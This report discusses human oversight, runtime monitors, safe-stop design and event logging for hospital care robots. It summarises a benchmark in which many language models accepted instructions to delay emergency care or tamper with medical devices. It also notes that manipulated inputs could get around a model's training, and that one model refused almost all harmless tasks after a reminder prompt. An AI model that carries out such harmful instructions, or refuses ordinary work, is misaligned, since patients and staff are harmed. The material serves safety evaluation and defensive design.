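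Neither article sets a staffing level, and Article 26 leaves the hospital free to organise its own resources, so the protection depends heavily on the word "effectively". *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests cannot easily handle this requirement. An inspector with a checklist can confirm that the robot has a stop button and that the nurse has a training certificate, but cannot confirm that she would reach the button in time.

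At 3 a.m., the only nurse on the ward may be changing a dressing behind a closed door when the robot stops across another patient's doorway. She is competent, trained and authorized to stop or move the robot, but she lacks support because nobody can take over the dressing. For her oversight to be effective, the alert has to reach her where she is working and show whether the problem can wait. She also needs a way to deal with the problem from there, or a colleague who will. The hospital can measure effectiveness as the time from the fault until nobody is in danger, including on busy nights. If a blocked doorway must be cleared within one minute and she takes four, oversight is not effective, even if she is well trained.

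The AI Act requires the manufacturer to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but a tired nurse can be aware of the bias and still have it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the Act for focusing on providers without adequately addressing design and context as causes of the bias. On a night ward, context includes how many other patients the nurse is looking after.

### What published systems leave unspecified

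A hospital that looks to existing care robots for a model will find gaps in the documentation. Ragusa, Guiducci and Cavallo (2027) reviewed 93 systems, mostly for remote and home care, in *From AI-Enabled Remote Patient Monitoring Toward Agentic Robotics*, released in November 2026 ahead of its journal volume. They sorted the systems by who has the authority to act and looked for safeguards beyond data protection, such as human oversight, override, audit records, safety limits and clear accountability.

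| Who has the authority to act | Systems | No safeguard found, or too little information |
|---|---|---|
| A person acts on the system's analysis or advice | 67 | 20 (29.9%) |
| A person authorises or supervises the system's action | 14 | 1 (7.1%) |
| The system acts within set limits, without immediate confirmation | 8 | 2 (25.0%) |
| All systems, including 4 that only sense, predict or relay data | 93 | 24 (25.8%) |

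Ragusa and colleagues stress that missing documentation does not prove that a prototype had no safeguards. But a single documented safeguard kept a system out of the right-hand column, so a paper could describe human approval and still omit who may stop the robot. The true gaps are therefore probably wider than 25.8%.

Only 16 of the systems in the review had a robot body, and none of those had reached sustained use. The four systems that had reached sustained use all leave the action to people. The review therefore contains no precedent for a robot that acts alone in routine care, though such robots may exist, because the review left out most ward robots. According to the review, a reader should be able to find out who can stop the robot, reverse an automated action, interpret an alert and review what happened. The seller should answer each of these questions in writing.

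### How many robots can one person supervise?

If every robot needs its own supervisor, the hospital saves little, so it will want one person to look after several. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, describe a way to estimate the maximum. Neglect time is how long, on average, a person can ignore a robot before its performance drops below a chosen level. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to bring it back to its best. The maximum number of robots, called fan-out, is:

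fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a robot can work alone for 12 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of attention, fan-out is 12/3 + 1 = 5. While one robot works alone, the supervisor has time for four others.

But supervising five robots leaves no time for anything else, because each robot takes 3 minutes in every 15, or 20% of the supervisor's attention. Olsen and Goodrich call this share "attention demand" in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*.

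Crandall and colleagues treat fan-out as an upper bound for identical robots that do not affect one another. Robots on a ward can affect one another because they share a corridor and a lift, and several may need help at once. The table gives results from a standard queueing model in which both times vary randomly around the same averages (with exponential distributions) and robots wait in line for one supervisor.

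| Robots | Share of supervisor's time | Calls that find the supervisor busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0% | 0 min |
| 2 | 38% | 20% | 0.6 min |
| 3 | 55% | 38% | 1.4 min |
| 4 | 69% | 55% | 2.4 min |
| 5 | 80% | 69% | 3.7 min |

With five robots, the supervisor is busy only 80% of the time, because robots waiting in line do no work and make no new calls. Even so, more than two-thirds of calls have to wait. A nurse with other duties who can spare five minutes in every 15 can look after only one robot, because two would need six minutes.

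Experiments with other remote vehicles support a lower figure. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, simulated an operator in charge of several drones. Accounting for waiting times cut the number of drones an operator was predicted to handle by up to 67%, mostly because operators lost track of the situation. When operators only had to handle exceptions, the cut was still 36%. A 67% cut would reduce five robots to one, and a 36% cut would reduce them to three.

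The formula also doesn't account for the supervisor's own judgement. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) reports a study in which the two most common fan-out models overestimated how many robots people could manage. The paper distinguishes how long a robot can work alone from how long the supervisor thinks it can. If a nurse doesn't trust the robots and checks each one every five minutes, her fan-out is 5/3 + 1, or about 2.7, so she can supervise two robots, even though each could have worked alone for 12 minutes.

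*Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, by contrast, found that the largest manageable team was always at least as big as fan-out in its analysis and simulations of robots surveying an area. That may well be right for surveying, where a waiting robot mainly causes delay, but a hospital robot may block a fire door while it waits. Fan-out measures average performance and was not meant as a safety limit, so a robot with a neglect time of 12 minutes can still walk into somebody in the first minute.

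### Robots that need staff to help them

Two simulation studies from late 2026 count the time that staff spend loading, unloading and cleaning delivery robots without arms.

In *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots*, Siwek and Świetlicka (October 2026) replayed days drawn from 33,079 transport requests recorded at the University Medical Center Freiburg. The records omit the contents and urgency of each delivery and the number of staff working, so the researchers had to assume these. In the main experiment, two transporters worked at night, eight by day and seven in the evening, and they also had to help the robots.

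Two robots made the service slightly worse over 30 paired runs. The share of late or unfinished requests rose by 0.37 percentage points from 6.60%, and for urgent requests it rose by 0.82 points from 3.79%. Helping the robots took 56.4 staff minutes per 100 beds a day. Staff also lost 11.5 minutes of longer breaks between deliveries, time they might have used for other work.

An updated version of the model added the time people and robots spend travelling to each pickup. Across 2,160 runs, the robots brought no stable improvement. In one scenario, when people worked without robots, doubling the assumed lift capacity cut the share of late deliveries from 55.11% to 3.18%. A hospital whose porters spend much of their time waiting for lifts should probably reduce those waits before it buys a robot.

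In the November study, *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help*, Siwek and Świetlicka (2026) examined when calls for help reach staff. They used the same requests with a larger workforce of 62 transporters, eight of them at night. Dispatch software sent one of two robots whenever it predicted that doing so would reduce delays. The robots made only 2.6 trips a day but needed 6.5 calls to staff, who took an average of 6.3 minutes to arrive.

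Where transporters gave some or all of the help robots needed, 46% of robot trips began when no transporter was free. That share was 18% when the researchers sent out about as many robots at random. The software tended to choose robots when people were busiest, so nobody was free to load them.

The researchers then added a rule that a robot may leave only if someone is free to help at both ends. Calls fell to 3.6 a day. Average lateness, with urgent requests counted four times, fell from 1.081 to 0.994 minutes per request, though people working without robots still did better, at 0.968. Most of the gain came from using the robots less, and the staff time the robots saved fell from 11.9 to 6.5 minutes a day.

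Robots' disadvantage against human transport roughly halved when they could leave their load without a person to receive it. The humanoid in task B could gain this benefit by using its arms to put the box into the cabinet, provided that failed grasps do not generate just as many calls. Robots that worked only at night still made lateness slightly worse, even though only four transporters were on duty then.

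Neither study tested a real robot. In the November model, staff become unavailable in regular half-hour cycles and answer every call. On a real ward, one emergency can occupy everyone for an hour. Siwek and Świetlicka expect such bursts to make robots that depend on staff more costly. They also found that saving staff minutes did not necessarily give transporters more time for their other duties, so a hospital should count the calls and record when they come.

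### Interruptions, alarms and misplaced trust

Even when a robot is working properly, its calls can cause harm by interrupting nurses. In 2010, Westbrook and colleagues published observations of 98 nurses giving 4,271 medicines in two Sydney hospitals. Each interruption was associated with 12.7% more clinical errors, such as a wrong dose. The estimated risk of a major error rose from 2.3% with no interruptions to 4.7% with four. The study was observational, so busier or more difficult cases may explain part of the link. If the night-ward robot needed 2.5 calls per trip, as the simulated robots did, ten deliveries in a ten-hour night would mean a call every 24 minutes on average.

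Frequent alarms lead to alarm fatigue, in which staff respond more slowly or stop responding because most alarms do not matter. In a study published in 2014, Drew and colleagues recorded more than 2.5 million alarms from 77 intensive care beds in one month. They checked 12,671 arrhythmia alarms and found that 88.8% were false. Bonafide and colleagues reviewed video recordings from a children's hospital and reported in 2015 that nurses responded more slowly when the same patient's recent alarms had needed no action. Nurses would learn to ignore alerts from a robot that sent one whenever it hesitated.

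Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine even when it is wrong. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The least experienced group chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced group's accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. Nurses checking a label may do better, because a label is much easier to read than a mammogram, but they would also see far fewer mistakes and have less reason to expect one.

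In task B, if the nurse has to accept each of 30 grasps a night on a touchscreen, she will probably learn to press "yes" without looking. One barcode scan before the box goes into the cabinet is better, because the result does not depend on how much she trusts the robot. The robot should also interrupt her only for a problem that affects a patient or a medicine. If it cannot find the lift, it can wait for an operator.

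### Remote centres and ward staff

A remote supervision centre could take most technical calls away from the ward. Its operators have no patients to look after, and they can share the work. In aviation, researchers study "m:N operations", in which a team of m pilots manages N aircraft. *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations*, a NASA paper, notes that these pilots have to switch their attention between aircraft and between tasks. On the assumptions in the queueing table, the average wait would be 3.7 minutes if two operators supervised five robots each, and 2.6 minutes if they shared all ten.

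Supervising a robot from a distance makes it harder to intervene in time. With a half-second delay, a robot moving at 0.5 metres a second travels another 25 centimetres before a command takes effect. An operator who switches to a robot in trouble also needs time to understand the scene, and Crandall and colleagues note that the robot's performance may keep falling during that time. If the connection drops, the operator cannot intervene at all.

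The operator also lacks local knowledge. The nurse knows that the man in bed 3 gets up at about three every night and is frightened of the robot, but the operator sees only a person in a corridor on the screen.

For tasks A and B, the operator should handle movement problems, such as a missed grasp or a jammed door, and the nurse should decide anything that concerns a patient. Both must be able to stop the robot. If the connection fails, the robot should park and the nurse should know that remote help is unavailable. Task C needs somebody in the room, so a remote centre can't replace ward staff for that task.

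### The technicians who keep robots working

Robots also need people to charge, clean, restart and repair them. Porfirio, McDermott and colleagues (2026) call these people "robot wranglers" in *Designing for Robot Wranglers*, which reviews 36 research papers that mention their work. This work ranges from routine maintenance to stepping in when a robot misbehaves and explaining the robot to bystanders. Porfirio and colleagues warn that the work often goes unnoticed and can fall to people who haven't been assigned to it.

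One team's experience with a robot at a university help desk shows why it matters who is on duty. A fault sometimes left the robot moving its arms until someone reset it. One day the main wrangler was in a meeting and nobody else was available. The robot went unsupervised for several hours, and the wrangler returned to find its joints overheating.

A hat shop in Japan split the supervision of its robot between a member of staff and a remote expert. The member of staff, who had no robotics training, stayed near the robot, stopped it when a child ran towards it and used a manual to deal with common faults. For harder problems, the expert connected to the robot, suggested a temporary fix and then searched the logs for the cause. A hospital could copy this by training a porter to supervise the robot on site.

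Porfirio and colleagues also describe a hospital robot, though their case is imagined. A nurse with her hands full can't make the robot understand her spoken instructions. A hospital engineer begins work on a proper fix, which will take weeks. Meanwhile, managers change the medicine schedule to suit the robot, which annoys the nurses. The case is a believable account of how a technical fault can become a problem for staff, but it is not evidence.

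Hospital engineers often work mainly by day. If no trained technician or porter is on the night rota, a nurse will end up restarting the robot, and the hospital should subtract the time this takes from the time the robot saves.

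## Specifying how the robot behaves when nobody is watching

For much of the night, nobody will be close enough to the robot to correct it. The hospital therefore has to decide beforehand how the robot handles instructions, when it refuses them and how it stops. The hospital should write these decisions into the contract clearly enough that the manufacturer can implement them and a tester can check them.

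### From a spoken instruction to a movement

Suppose a nurse meets the robot in the corridor at two in the morning and tells it to bring blood-pressure tablets from the pharmacy to cabinet 4. The robot's software should run four checks before the robot moves and a fifth after the delivery.

| Step | Example of a failure | What the robot should do |
|---|---|---|
| Who is asking? | The software mistakes a visitor's voice for the nurse's | Ask for a staff badge |
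| Are they authorised? | A cleaner orders a medicine | Refuse, and say who can order it |
| Is the task permitted? | The nurse wants the tablets taken straight to the patient | Refuse, and offer the cabinet instead |
| Is it safe here and now? | A patient is standing in the doorway | Wait, then try another route |
| Act | Two grasps fail | Hand over to the remote operator |
| Confirm | The box is in the cabinet but the lock has not closed | Stay there and call the nurse |

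A badge is better than a voice for the first identity check, and it also gives the software the person's role. The software can then look up which orders that role may give, and on which wards, without using a language model. Patients and visitors should also be able to stop the robot, so stopping it should not require a badge.

A bare refusal can be dangerous. If a patient asks the linen robot to help her up and it replies only that it can't, she may try to get up alone. The robot should tell her that it is calling a nurse, send the alert and keep still.

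An early mistake can also pass through every later check. If the nurse says "cabinet 4" and the software registers "cabinet 14", she is still authorised, the task is still permitted and the corridor may well be clear. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how an error at one stage changes the inputs to later stages, and argues against assessing each part in isolation. To catch this mistake, the robot repeats the medicine and the cabinet number before it leaves, so that the nurse can correct it.

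The last check should not depend on the model that did the work, because a model that misread the label may report success. A barcode scanner can confirm that the box is the right one, and a switch in the lock can confirm that the door has closed.

In *A Roadmap for Physical AI Foundation Models in Robotics*, Ando proposes a format for passing instructions from the model to the rest of the robot, in which the model's output is a proposal that other software must approve before anything moves. Each proposal lists the task, the conditions that must hold first, the limits on speed and force, and a fallback such as stopping, retreating, asking or handing over to an operator. It also specifies whether the software may go ahead after checking the proposal or must wait for a person. The controllers inside the robot keep the final power to stop it.

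Proposals in this format expire, after 500 milliseconds in Ando's example. Without an expiry time, a robot could act on information about the corridor from before a patient stepped into it. Ando reports no trial of the format, but a hospital could still use the format's list of fields to question a manufacturer.

### How often language models accept harmful instructions

Some robots use a language model to turn a request into a series of steps, so it would help if the model reliably refused harmful requests. In April 2026, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) tested 72 language models for such refusals in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*.

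The researchers defined nine kinds of prohibited behaviour, including delaying an emergency response, breaching privacy and tampering with medical devices. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote 30 instructions for each kind, 270 in total, except that it repeatedly refused to write instructions for three kinds, so the researchers used a smaller model, GPT-4.1 mini, for those. They edited instructions that sounded unnatural, and GPT-5 classified each one as violating at least one of the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics. GPT-5.4 then rewrote every instruction into a harmless counterpart so the researchers could detect models that refused everything.

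Each model received a text description of a patient room and 11 robot skills, such as picking up an object, followed by a single instruction. It could either choose skills to carry out or refuse the instruction. GPT-5.4 judged whether each response violated any of the ethical principles, and the violation rate is the share of responses that did.

| Models | Violation rate |
|---|---|
| All 72, average | 54.4% |
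| Best model | 6.3% |
| Worst model | 98.1% |
| 26 proprietary models, median | 23.7% |
| 46 models with downloadable weights, median | 72.8% |

Even the best model violated the principles on 17 of the 270 instructions. Models were generally more likely to follow instructions to delay an emergency response or adjust a device than instructions to steal supplies or wreck equipment. Nakao and Takemoto suggest that the first kind looks more like ordinary clinical work. If so, the instructions that models were more likely to follow are also the ones in which a tired nurse would be less likely to notice a problem.

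Newer models did better, as did larger ones among those with downloadable weights. Downloadable models did worse than the others, but a hospital may need one if it can't send patient data outside or if the robot has to keep working without a network.

Medical training made little difference to the violation rate. The rate was 3.4 percentage points lower on average in 14 medical models than in the general models they came from, but only seven of the 14 improved, which is what chance would produce.

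Adding a reminder to behave responsibly reduced violations only slightly. Across the 17 models with violation rates above 80%, the average rate fell from 90.1% to 84.6%. The reminder also made one medical model refuse 96.3% of the harmless instructions, up from 7.0%.

The test measured only whether a model accepts an instruction. The simulation assumed that every skill worked, and it had no cameras, motors or moving people. A physical robot might fail to carry out a harmful plan, or a runtime monitor might block it. A model that refuses every harmful instruction could still steer a robot into somebody. The vision-language-action model in the night-ward robot produces movements directly, so these results are only indirect evidence about it.

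The models also saw only the words of each instruction, not who gave it. One instruction was to increase the oxygen supply on a life-support machine immediately, which would be alarming from a visitor but might be correct from a doctor. Training can't teach a model to tell these cases apart if it doesn't know who is speaking, which is a good reason to check authorisation separately.

GPT models did most of the writing, checking and judging, so they may share blind spots. However, the researchers read 45 responses themselves and found the judgements reasonable. The instructions were also direct, whereas someone could manipulate a model's input to get around its training. The broad differences between models are probably more reliable than the exact rates. A hospital should ask for results on the model and version in its own robot, since models released after April may do better.

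### Runtime monitors and the problem of meaning

The robot's runtime monitor calculates many times a second where the model's proposed movement would put the robot a moment later. If the movement would exceed a speed or force limit or enter a forbidden area, the monitor can reduce the movement instead of blocking it.

Stopping distance is a good basis for one of these limits. If the robot moves at speed v, reacts after a delay t and brakes with deceleration a, then:

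stopping distance = v × t + v² / (2a)

With a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking at 1.5 m/s², halving the robot's speed from 1 m/s to 0.5 m/s cuts its stopping distance by about two-thirds, from about 0.53 m to 0.18 m.

The monitor can also use the formula in reverse to calculate a speed limit from the available distance. If a patient is standing 0.5 m ahead and the robot must stop 0.2 m short of her, its speed limit is about 0.7 m/s. The monitor enforces this limit regardless of what speed the model commands or why.

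In February 2026, Kim, Chen and colleagues argued in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* that safety mechanisms have to be separate from the model. They accept that training improves a model's usual behaviour, but it does not stop a wrong output from reaching the motors. Catastrophic failures are also so rare in training data that models learn least about the worst cases. Engineers can also test or replace a separate module without retraining the model.

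One objection to fixed limits is that they don't account for what an action means. A monitor that checks only speed and force will let the robot carry the wrong tablets to the cabinet, as long as it moves slowly and gently. Kim and colleagues make the same point about a robot handing somebody a knife, which a collision filter cannot identify as dangerous.

The proposed design has two gates. A decision gate checks the plan, possibly with a second AI model, and can reject it or ask the person what they meant. An action gate then enforces physical limits on each command, including commands from approved plans.

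A second model is less useful as a check if it makes the same mistakes as the robot's model. Suppose the robot's model accepts one harmful instruction in five and the checking model misses one in five. If their errors are unrelated, 4% of harmful instructions get past both. If they fail on exactly the same instructions, 20% do, the same as with no checking model. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that models from different companies may share training data and therefore errors, and that a large checking model may be slow.

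Their paper argues from examples and reports no experiments, but the violation rates that Nakao and Takemoto found are strong evidence for its claim that a hospital should not rely on training alone. Its other claim, that a decision gate can judge meaning well enough, remains unproven.

A hospital can avoid much of this difficulty because its robot has few tasks. Checking a barcode against the pharmacy's order takes no judgement, and a short list of permitted destinations can exclude patients' beds. AI judgement matters much more for a household robot that has to deal with almost any request. Task C is closer to the household case, since no list covers every way a patient might show pain or change her mind.

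Fixed rules can also make the robot stop at the wrong moment. In another of Kim and colleagues' examples, a robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks into its path. A rule against hot objects near children would freeze the robot with the pan still in its hand. Kim and colleagues would have the robot slow down, keep 1 m from the child instead of the usual 0.3 m, and put the pan down farther away.

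### Why cutting the power is dangerous

Most industrial machines are safe without power, but a robot that balances actively falls over. A 60 kg robot whose centre of mass drops 0.7 m releases about 410 joules (60 × 9.81 × 0.7). The same robot walking at 1 m/s has only 30 joules of kinetic energy (½ × 60 × 1²). A patient underneath would not absorb all of the fall's energy, but an emergency stop that cut the power could turn a bump into a serious injury.

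Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) call this the "fail-passive gap" in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*. The Siemens team had a Unitree G1 pick up and drop a small cube in a 3 by 1.5 metre work area. A light curtain, which detects anyone crossing its beams, and an emergency-stop button signalled a safety controller, which sent the robot a wireless command to stop. The robot then had to keep its balance while stopping.

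Established methods can rate the safety of the equipment up to the point where the stop command leaves the controller. After that, safety depends on the G1 robot's ordinary computer and balancing software. In a Siemens reference design for conventional machines, two switches carry out the stop command by cutting the power, with about 1.5 dangerous failures per billion hours. Nobody has established a comparable figure for the G1's computer and software, so the researchers do not claim that the whole system meets a safety rating.

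The robot's measured stopping time was 0.3 to 1.0 seconds after it received the command, and the reported worst case for the whole chain is about 1.1 seconds. This total appears to assume a normal wireless delay. With the longest delay the system tolerates before it treats the connection as lost, the same figures add up to nearly 1.3 seconds.

If a robot kept moving at 0.5 m/s for all 1.1 seconds, it would travel 0.55 m, three times the 0.18 m calculated earlier. In that time, a person walking at 1.6 m/s, the approach speed used in the relevant standard, would cover nearly 1.8 m. The hospital should therefore base the monitor's limits on the slowest stop the manufacturer has measured with the robot carrying its usual load.

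The robot takes longer to stop when one foot is in the air, because it has to put the foot down first. Stopping too abruptly can also tip it over. A shorter stopping distance is therefore not always safer, which is unusual for a machine.

Agility Robotics, an American maker of humanoids, gave an earlier version of its Digit robot a "category 1" stop. Heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains that the motors keep their power until the robot can stop without falling, and Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that the power then goes off. Cutting power to a two-legged robot is safe only in a posture it can hold without power, so the hospital should ask what posture that is.

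### Can the robot stop safely at this moment?

Whether a stop succeeds also depends on what the robot is doing at the time. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that continuously predicts whether a stop would succeed. If the chance of a safe stop falls too low, the monitor can trigger the stop early.

In their task, a G1 took an object from a cart, carried it to another place and released it. The researchers recreated many moments of the task in simulation and triggered a stop at each one. The robot was supposed to end standing with its arms in a default position. When they sampled moments evenly through the task, about 28% of the stops failed. Stops were most likely to fail during picking and placing, typically because the upper body hit something while the legs stood still.

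A ward robot could have the same problem with its arm inside a medicine cabinet. If every stop sends the arms back to one default position, the hand may strike the shelf or pull a box out. The specification should require the robot to freeze its arm if it stops there, then withdraw it slowly along the path it followed going in.

On data from five new runs of the physical robot, the monitor recognised 94.1% of unsafe moments but would have raised a false alarm at 30% of safe ones. In simulation, the researchers could tune it to catch over 99% of unsafe moments, but it then misjudged 38% of safe ones. When the floor had higher friction, the share of unsafe moments it recognised fell from 88.8% to 74.7%, which matters in a building where the robot moves between polished corridors and rubber mats.

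Sun and colleagues say that accuracy above 99% meets SIL 2, a recognised level of reliability for safety functions. That claim is too generous, because the figure comes from simulated examples of one task and leaves out faults in the computer or sensors. Five months later, Ding and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the monitor, wrote that such a learned monitor can reduce the risk but is not enough by itself for certification.

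### Kneeling, sitting, rolling or keeping away

A robot can make a fall less dangerous by lowering itself first. If kneeling leaves its centre of mass only 0.3 m to drop, toppling over releases about 180 joules instead of 410. Every method of keeping people near the robot safe has drawbacks on a ward.

| Option | Advantage | Drawback on a ward |
|---|---|---|
| Standing still | Fast, and the robot can easily move on | Needs power and working balance software |
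| Kneeling | Less height to fall from | Takes time, and people may trip over the robot |
| Sitting | Can be stable without power, if designed for it | Blocks the corridor and takes time to undo |
| Four-wheeled base | Stays upright without power | Can still hit people or drop its load |
| Keeping distance | Avoids contact altogether | Needs space and reliable detection of people |

Agility's new robot, Digit 5, combines several of these. The company unveiled it in September 2026 for factories and warehouses, and says it can avoid people, stop or sit down when they come near. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees as somebody comes around a corner. According to *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (Claims Journal, 2026), it also gives visual and audible signals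 before it moves, but legged humanoids are still less predictable and riskier near people than similar robots on wheels.

Stop controls and sensors outside the robot can help too. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that Agility is working with the safety company FORT Robotics on a hand-held stop control and on sensing beyond the robot's own cameras. On a ward, a sensor at a corner could warn the robot about a patient it cannot yet see. Agility's Digit 5 is due to ship in 2027, so there is little evidence yet of how well this works in routine use.

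Sitting down whenever somebody approaches would be a poor rule for a hospital robot. If the robot takes two seconds to sit, a person walking at 1.2 m/s covers 2.4 m in that time and may reach it while it is still moving. A robot sitting in a corridor is also an obstacle for someone with a walking frame. For tasks A and B, a four-wheeled base avoids most of these problems. If the hospital still chooses a legged robot, it should slow down early, keep its distance and stand still as people pass. It should sit only when it has to stay somewhere for a while or can no longer rely on its balance.

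### When something goes wrong on the ward

Ding and colleagues cut the G1's network connection in four ways, three times each. Every time, the robot came to a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. This is encouraging, but 12 successes are statistically compatible with a failure rate as high as 22%.

A ward robot that stops when it loses its network connection can't stand in a corridor until morning, so it needs instructions for what to do next. After perhaps 30 seconds, it should walk slowly to the nearest parking place if its own sensors and software can get it there safely. Otherwise, it should sit where it is. It can't send an alert without a connection, so the ward's system should raise the alarm when the robot's regular signal stops. Once the connection returns, a person should restart the task so that the robot doesn't carry out an old command.

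**Low battery.** A legged robot has to sit down while it still has the power to do so. Digit 5's battery lasts 90 minutes, according to Claims Journal. Suppose the night-ward robot has the same battery life, and a delivery takes 10 minutes, the walk to the charger 4 minutes and a possible wait for the lift 5 minutes. The robot should then refuse any delivery if it has less than 19 minutes of power, or about 21% of a full charge. If a delay still leaves its battery nearly empty, it should sit down out of the way and call someone to collect the medicines.

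The fire alarm system should signal the robot directly, since a microphone may miss the alarm or mistake another sound for it. When it receives the signal, the robot should abandon its task and stay out of lifts. It must never stop in a fire doorway, because the door has to close. If a marked parking place is nearby and the way is clear, the robot should go there and sit. The hospital's fire officer should choose these places and make sure none is on an escape route.

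During a resuscitation in the corridor, staff will be running towards the robot with a trolley, and a robot that freezes or sits whenever people come close would block their way. It should leave the corridor as soon as the emergency call goes out, before the team arrives. If it is too late for that, it should stand still against the wall, because people can get around a stationary obstacle more easily. Staff also need a quick way to push it aside. A robot with wheels and a brake release is much easier to move than a 60 kg robot that has sat down.

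If the robot finds someone on the floor, it should stop at a distance, call a nurse and keep the person in view. It should not try to lift them or step over them. The case is harder when the patient has fallen against the robot or because of it. Yang and colleagues describe how a self-driving taxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian because its software misjudged the situation and made the car pull over instead of staying put. A robot that automatically walks to its parking place after a collision could make a similar mistake.

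After any contact, the robot should not take a step unless it needs to for balance. It should loosen its grip unless it is supporting somebody, and wait for a person to look underneath and around it. If the cameras lose sight of somebody nearby, the software should assume that the person is still there.

Suppose the software reports a fault halfway through Task C, while a patient is rising from a chair with a hand on the robot's arm. The default stop that Sun and colleagues used moves both arms to a fixed position, which would take away her support. In this task, a stop command has to make the robot hold its position, whether the command comes from the software, a voice or the emergency button.

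Holding is difficult for a robot on two legs. Suppose the patient puts 14 kg of her weight on the robot's hand, half a metre in front of its toes. This pulls the robot forward with a turning force of about 69 newton-metres. If its centre of mass is 12 cm behind its toes, its own weight resists with about 71 newton-metres. With slightly more load, the robot falls towards her unless it leans back or takes a step in time.

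The robot should keep supporting her and, if the chair is still there, slowly lower her back into it. The staff member beside her should be able to take over at any point. If the arm loses power, it should give way slowly, without dropping or locking. Before any patient leans on the robot, the manufacturer should demonstrate all of this with a weighted dummy, interrupting the movement at many points.

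## Specifying the records the robot must keep

A contract can require the robot to refuse a cleaner's order for medicine or to wait while a patient stands in a doorway. The hospital can check whether the robot did so only if the robot kept a usable record. A manufacturer's standard log may contain little beyond what its engineers need to repair faults, so the hospital should specify the records before signing the contract.

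### From an investigator's questions to log fields

An investigator will want answers to five questions, and each of them needs particular fields in the event log.

| Question | Fields the log needs |
|---|---|
| What happened? | Entry number, time, place, action, result |
| Who authorised it? | Badge number and role, order number, permission rule applied |
| What did the robot sense? | Barcode scans, distances, forces, battery level, links to camera images |
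| Which software was running? | Versions of the AI model, runtime monitor, permission rules and building map |
| Who intervened? | Who or what was in control, each handover, each stop and who triggered it |

Every entry should name who or what controlled the robot at that moment, and commands and movements need separate fields.

The log should also include actions the robot planned but did not take. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers of autonomous agents record rejected plans as well as inputs, outputs and outcomes. For a ward robot, the most useful of these are movements that the runtime monitor blocked or slowed. If the log shows that the monitor slows the robot 40 times a night outside the same room, the hospital can identify the doorway as dangerous before anyone is hurt.

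Some of the robot's software may run on computers outside it. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes a compliance checklist for AI used in hiring, and one item is whether the log records each request to an external AI component, the answer and the component's version. These records matter just as much for a robot that sends camera images to a model in a data centre, because the company running the model could replace it without changing anything on the robot.

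The log should also record changes to the hardware, because a replaced finger or a recalibrated camera can make unchanged software miss a box. Yang and colleagues list hardware auditability among the governance requirements that have no counterpart in purely digital AI.

An empty stretch in a log can mean nothing happened or the recording failed. The robot can write a short "still recording" entry every ten seconds so that anyone reading the log can tell which. The lift, the pharmacy system and the medicine cabinet keep their own logs, and somebody has to make sure they all use the same order number. The Singapore Consensus gives this job to whoever operates the software that coordinates the systems, which may well be the hospital.

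### A sample log for task B

In this hypothetical delivery, a nurse orders tablets shortly after two in the morning, local time. The robot writes about 100 entries a minute, and the table shows twelve of them.

| No. | Time (UTC) | In control | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4101 | 01:02:11.3 | Software | Nurse 27 (badge) orders item 8841 to cabinet 4, order 5520 |
| 4107 | 01:02:14.8 | Software | Robot repeats item and cabinet, nurse 27 confirms |
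| 4108 | 01:02:15.0 | Software | Rule 12 permits task; model 3.2.1, monitor 1.8, map 14 |
| 4850 | 01:09:40.2 | Software | First grasp fails, image 901 |
| 4881 | 01:09:58.6 | Software | Second grasp fails, image 902 |
| 4888 | 01:10:03.0 | Software | Robot calls operator |
| 4952 | 01:10:41.5 | Operator 3 | Operator takes over, video delay 0.2 s |
| 5018 | 01:11:20.8 | Operator 3 | Grasp succeeds, image 903 |
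| 5028 | 01:11:27.1 | Operator 3 | Scan reads item 8847, not 8841; monitor blocks departure |
| 5134 | 01:12:30.4 | Operator 3 | New box, scan reads item 8841 |
| 5143 | 01:12:36.0 | Software | Operator hands back control |
| 5993 | 01:21:05.7 | Software | Box in cabinet 4, lock closed |

An outsider can see from the entries that the nurse ordered the right item, the operator picked the wrong box, and the scan caught the mistake. The operator took 38.5 seconds to respond to the call. To find out why the first two grasps failed, an engineer would also need the images and the forces measured in the fingers. These are too bulky for the event log, so they belong in separate files that the log links to.

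### Records under EU machinery law

Hardly any of these fields are compulsory for a linen or medicine robot. The Machinery Regulation, whose text is on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law website, contains three relevant sets of requirements:

- The machine must identify the installed software that it needs to operate safely, and make this information easily accessible at all times. It must also collect evidence of any intervention in its software and any change to the software or its configuration.
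- The control system must keep a tracing log of interventions, and of safety software versions uploaded after the sale, for five years after each upload.
- If the machine has "self-evolving" behaviour and works with varying levels of autonomy, it must record data on the safety-related decisions of its software-based safety systems. The manufacturer must design it so that these data last for one year after collection.

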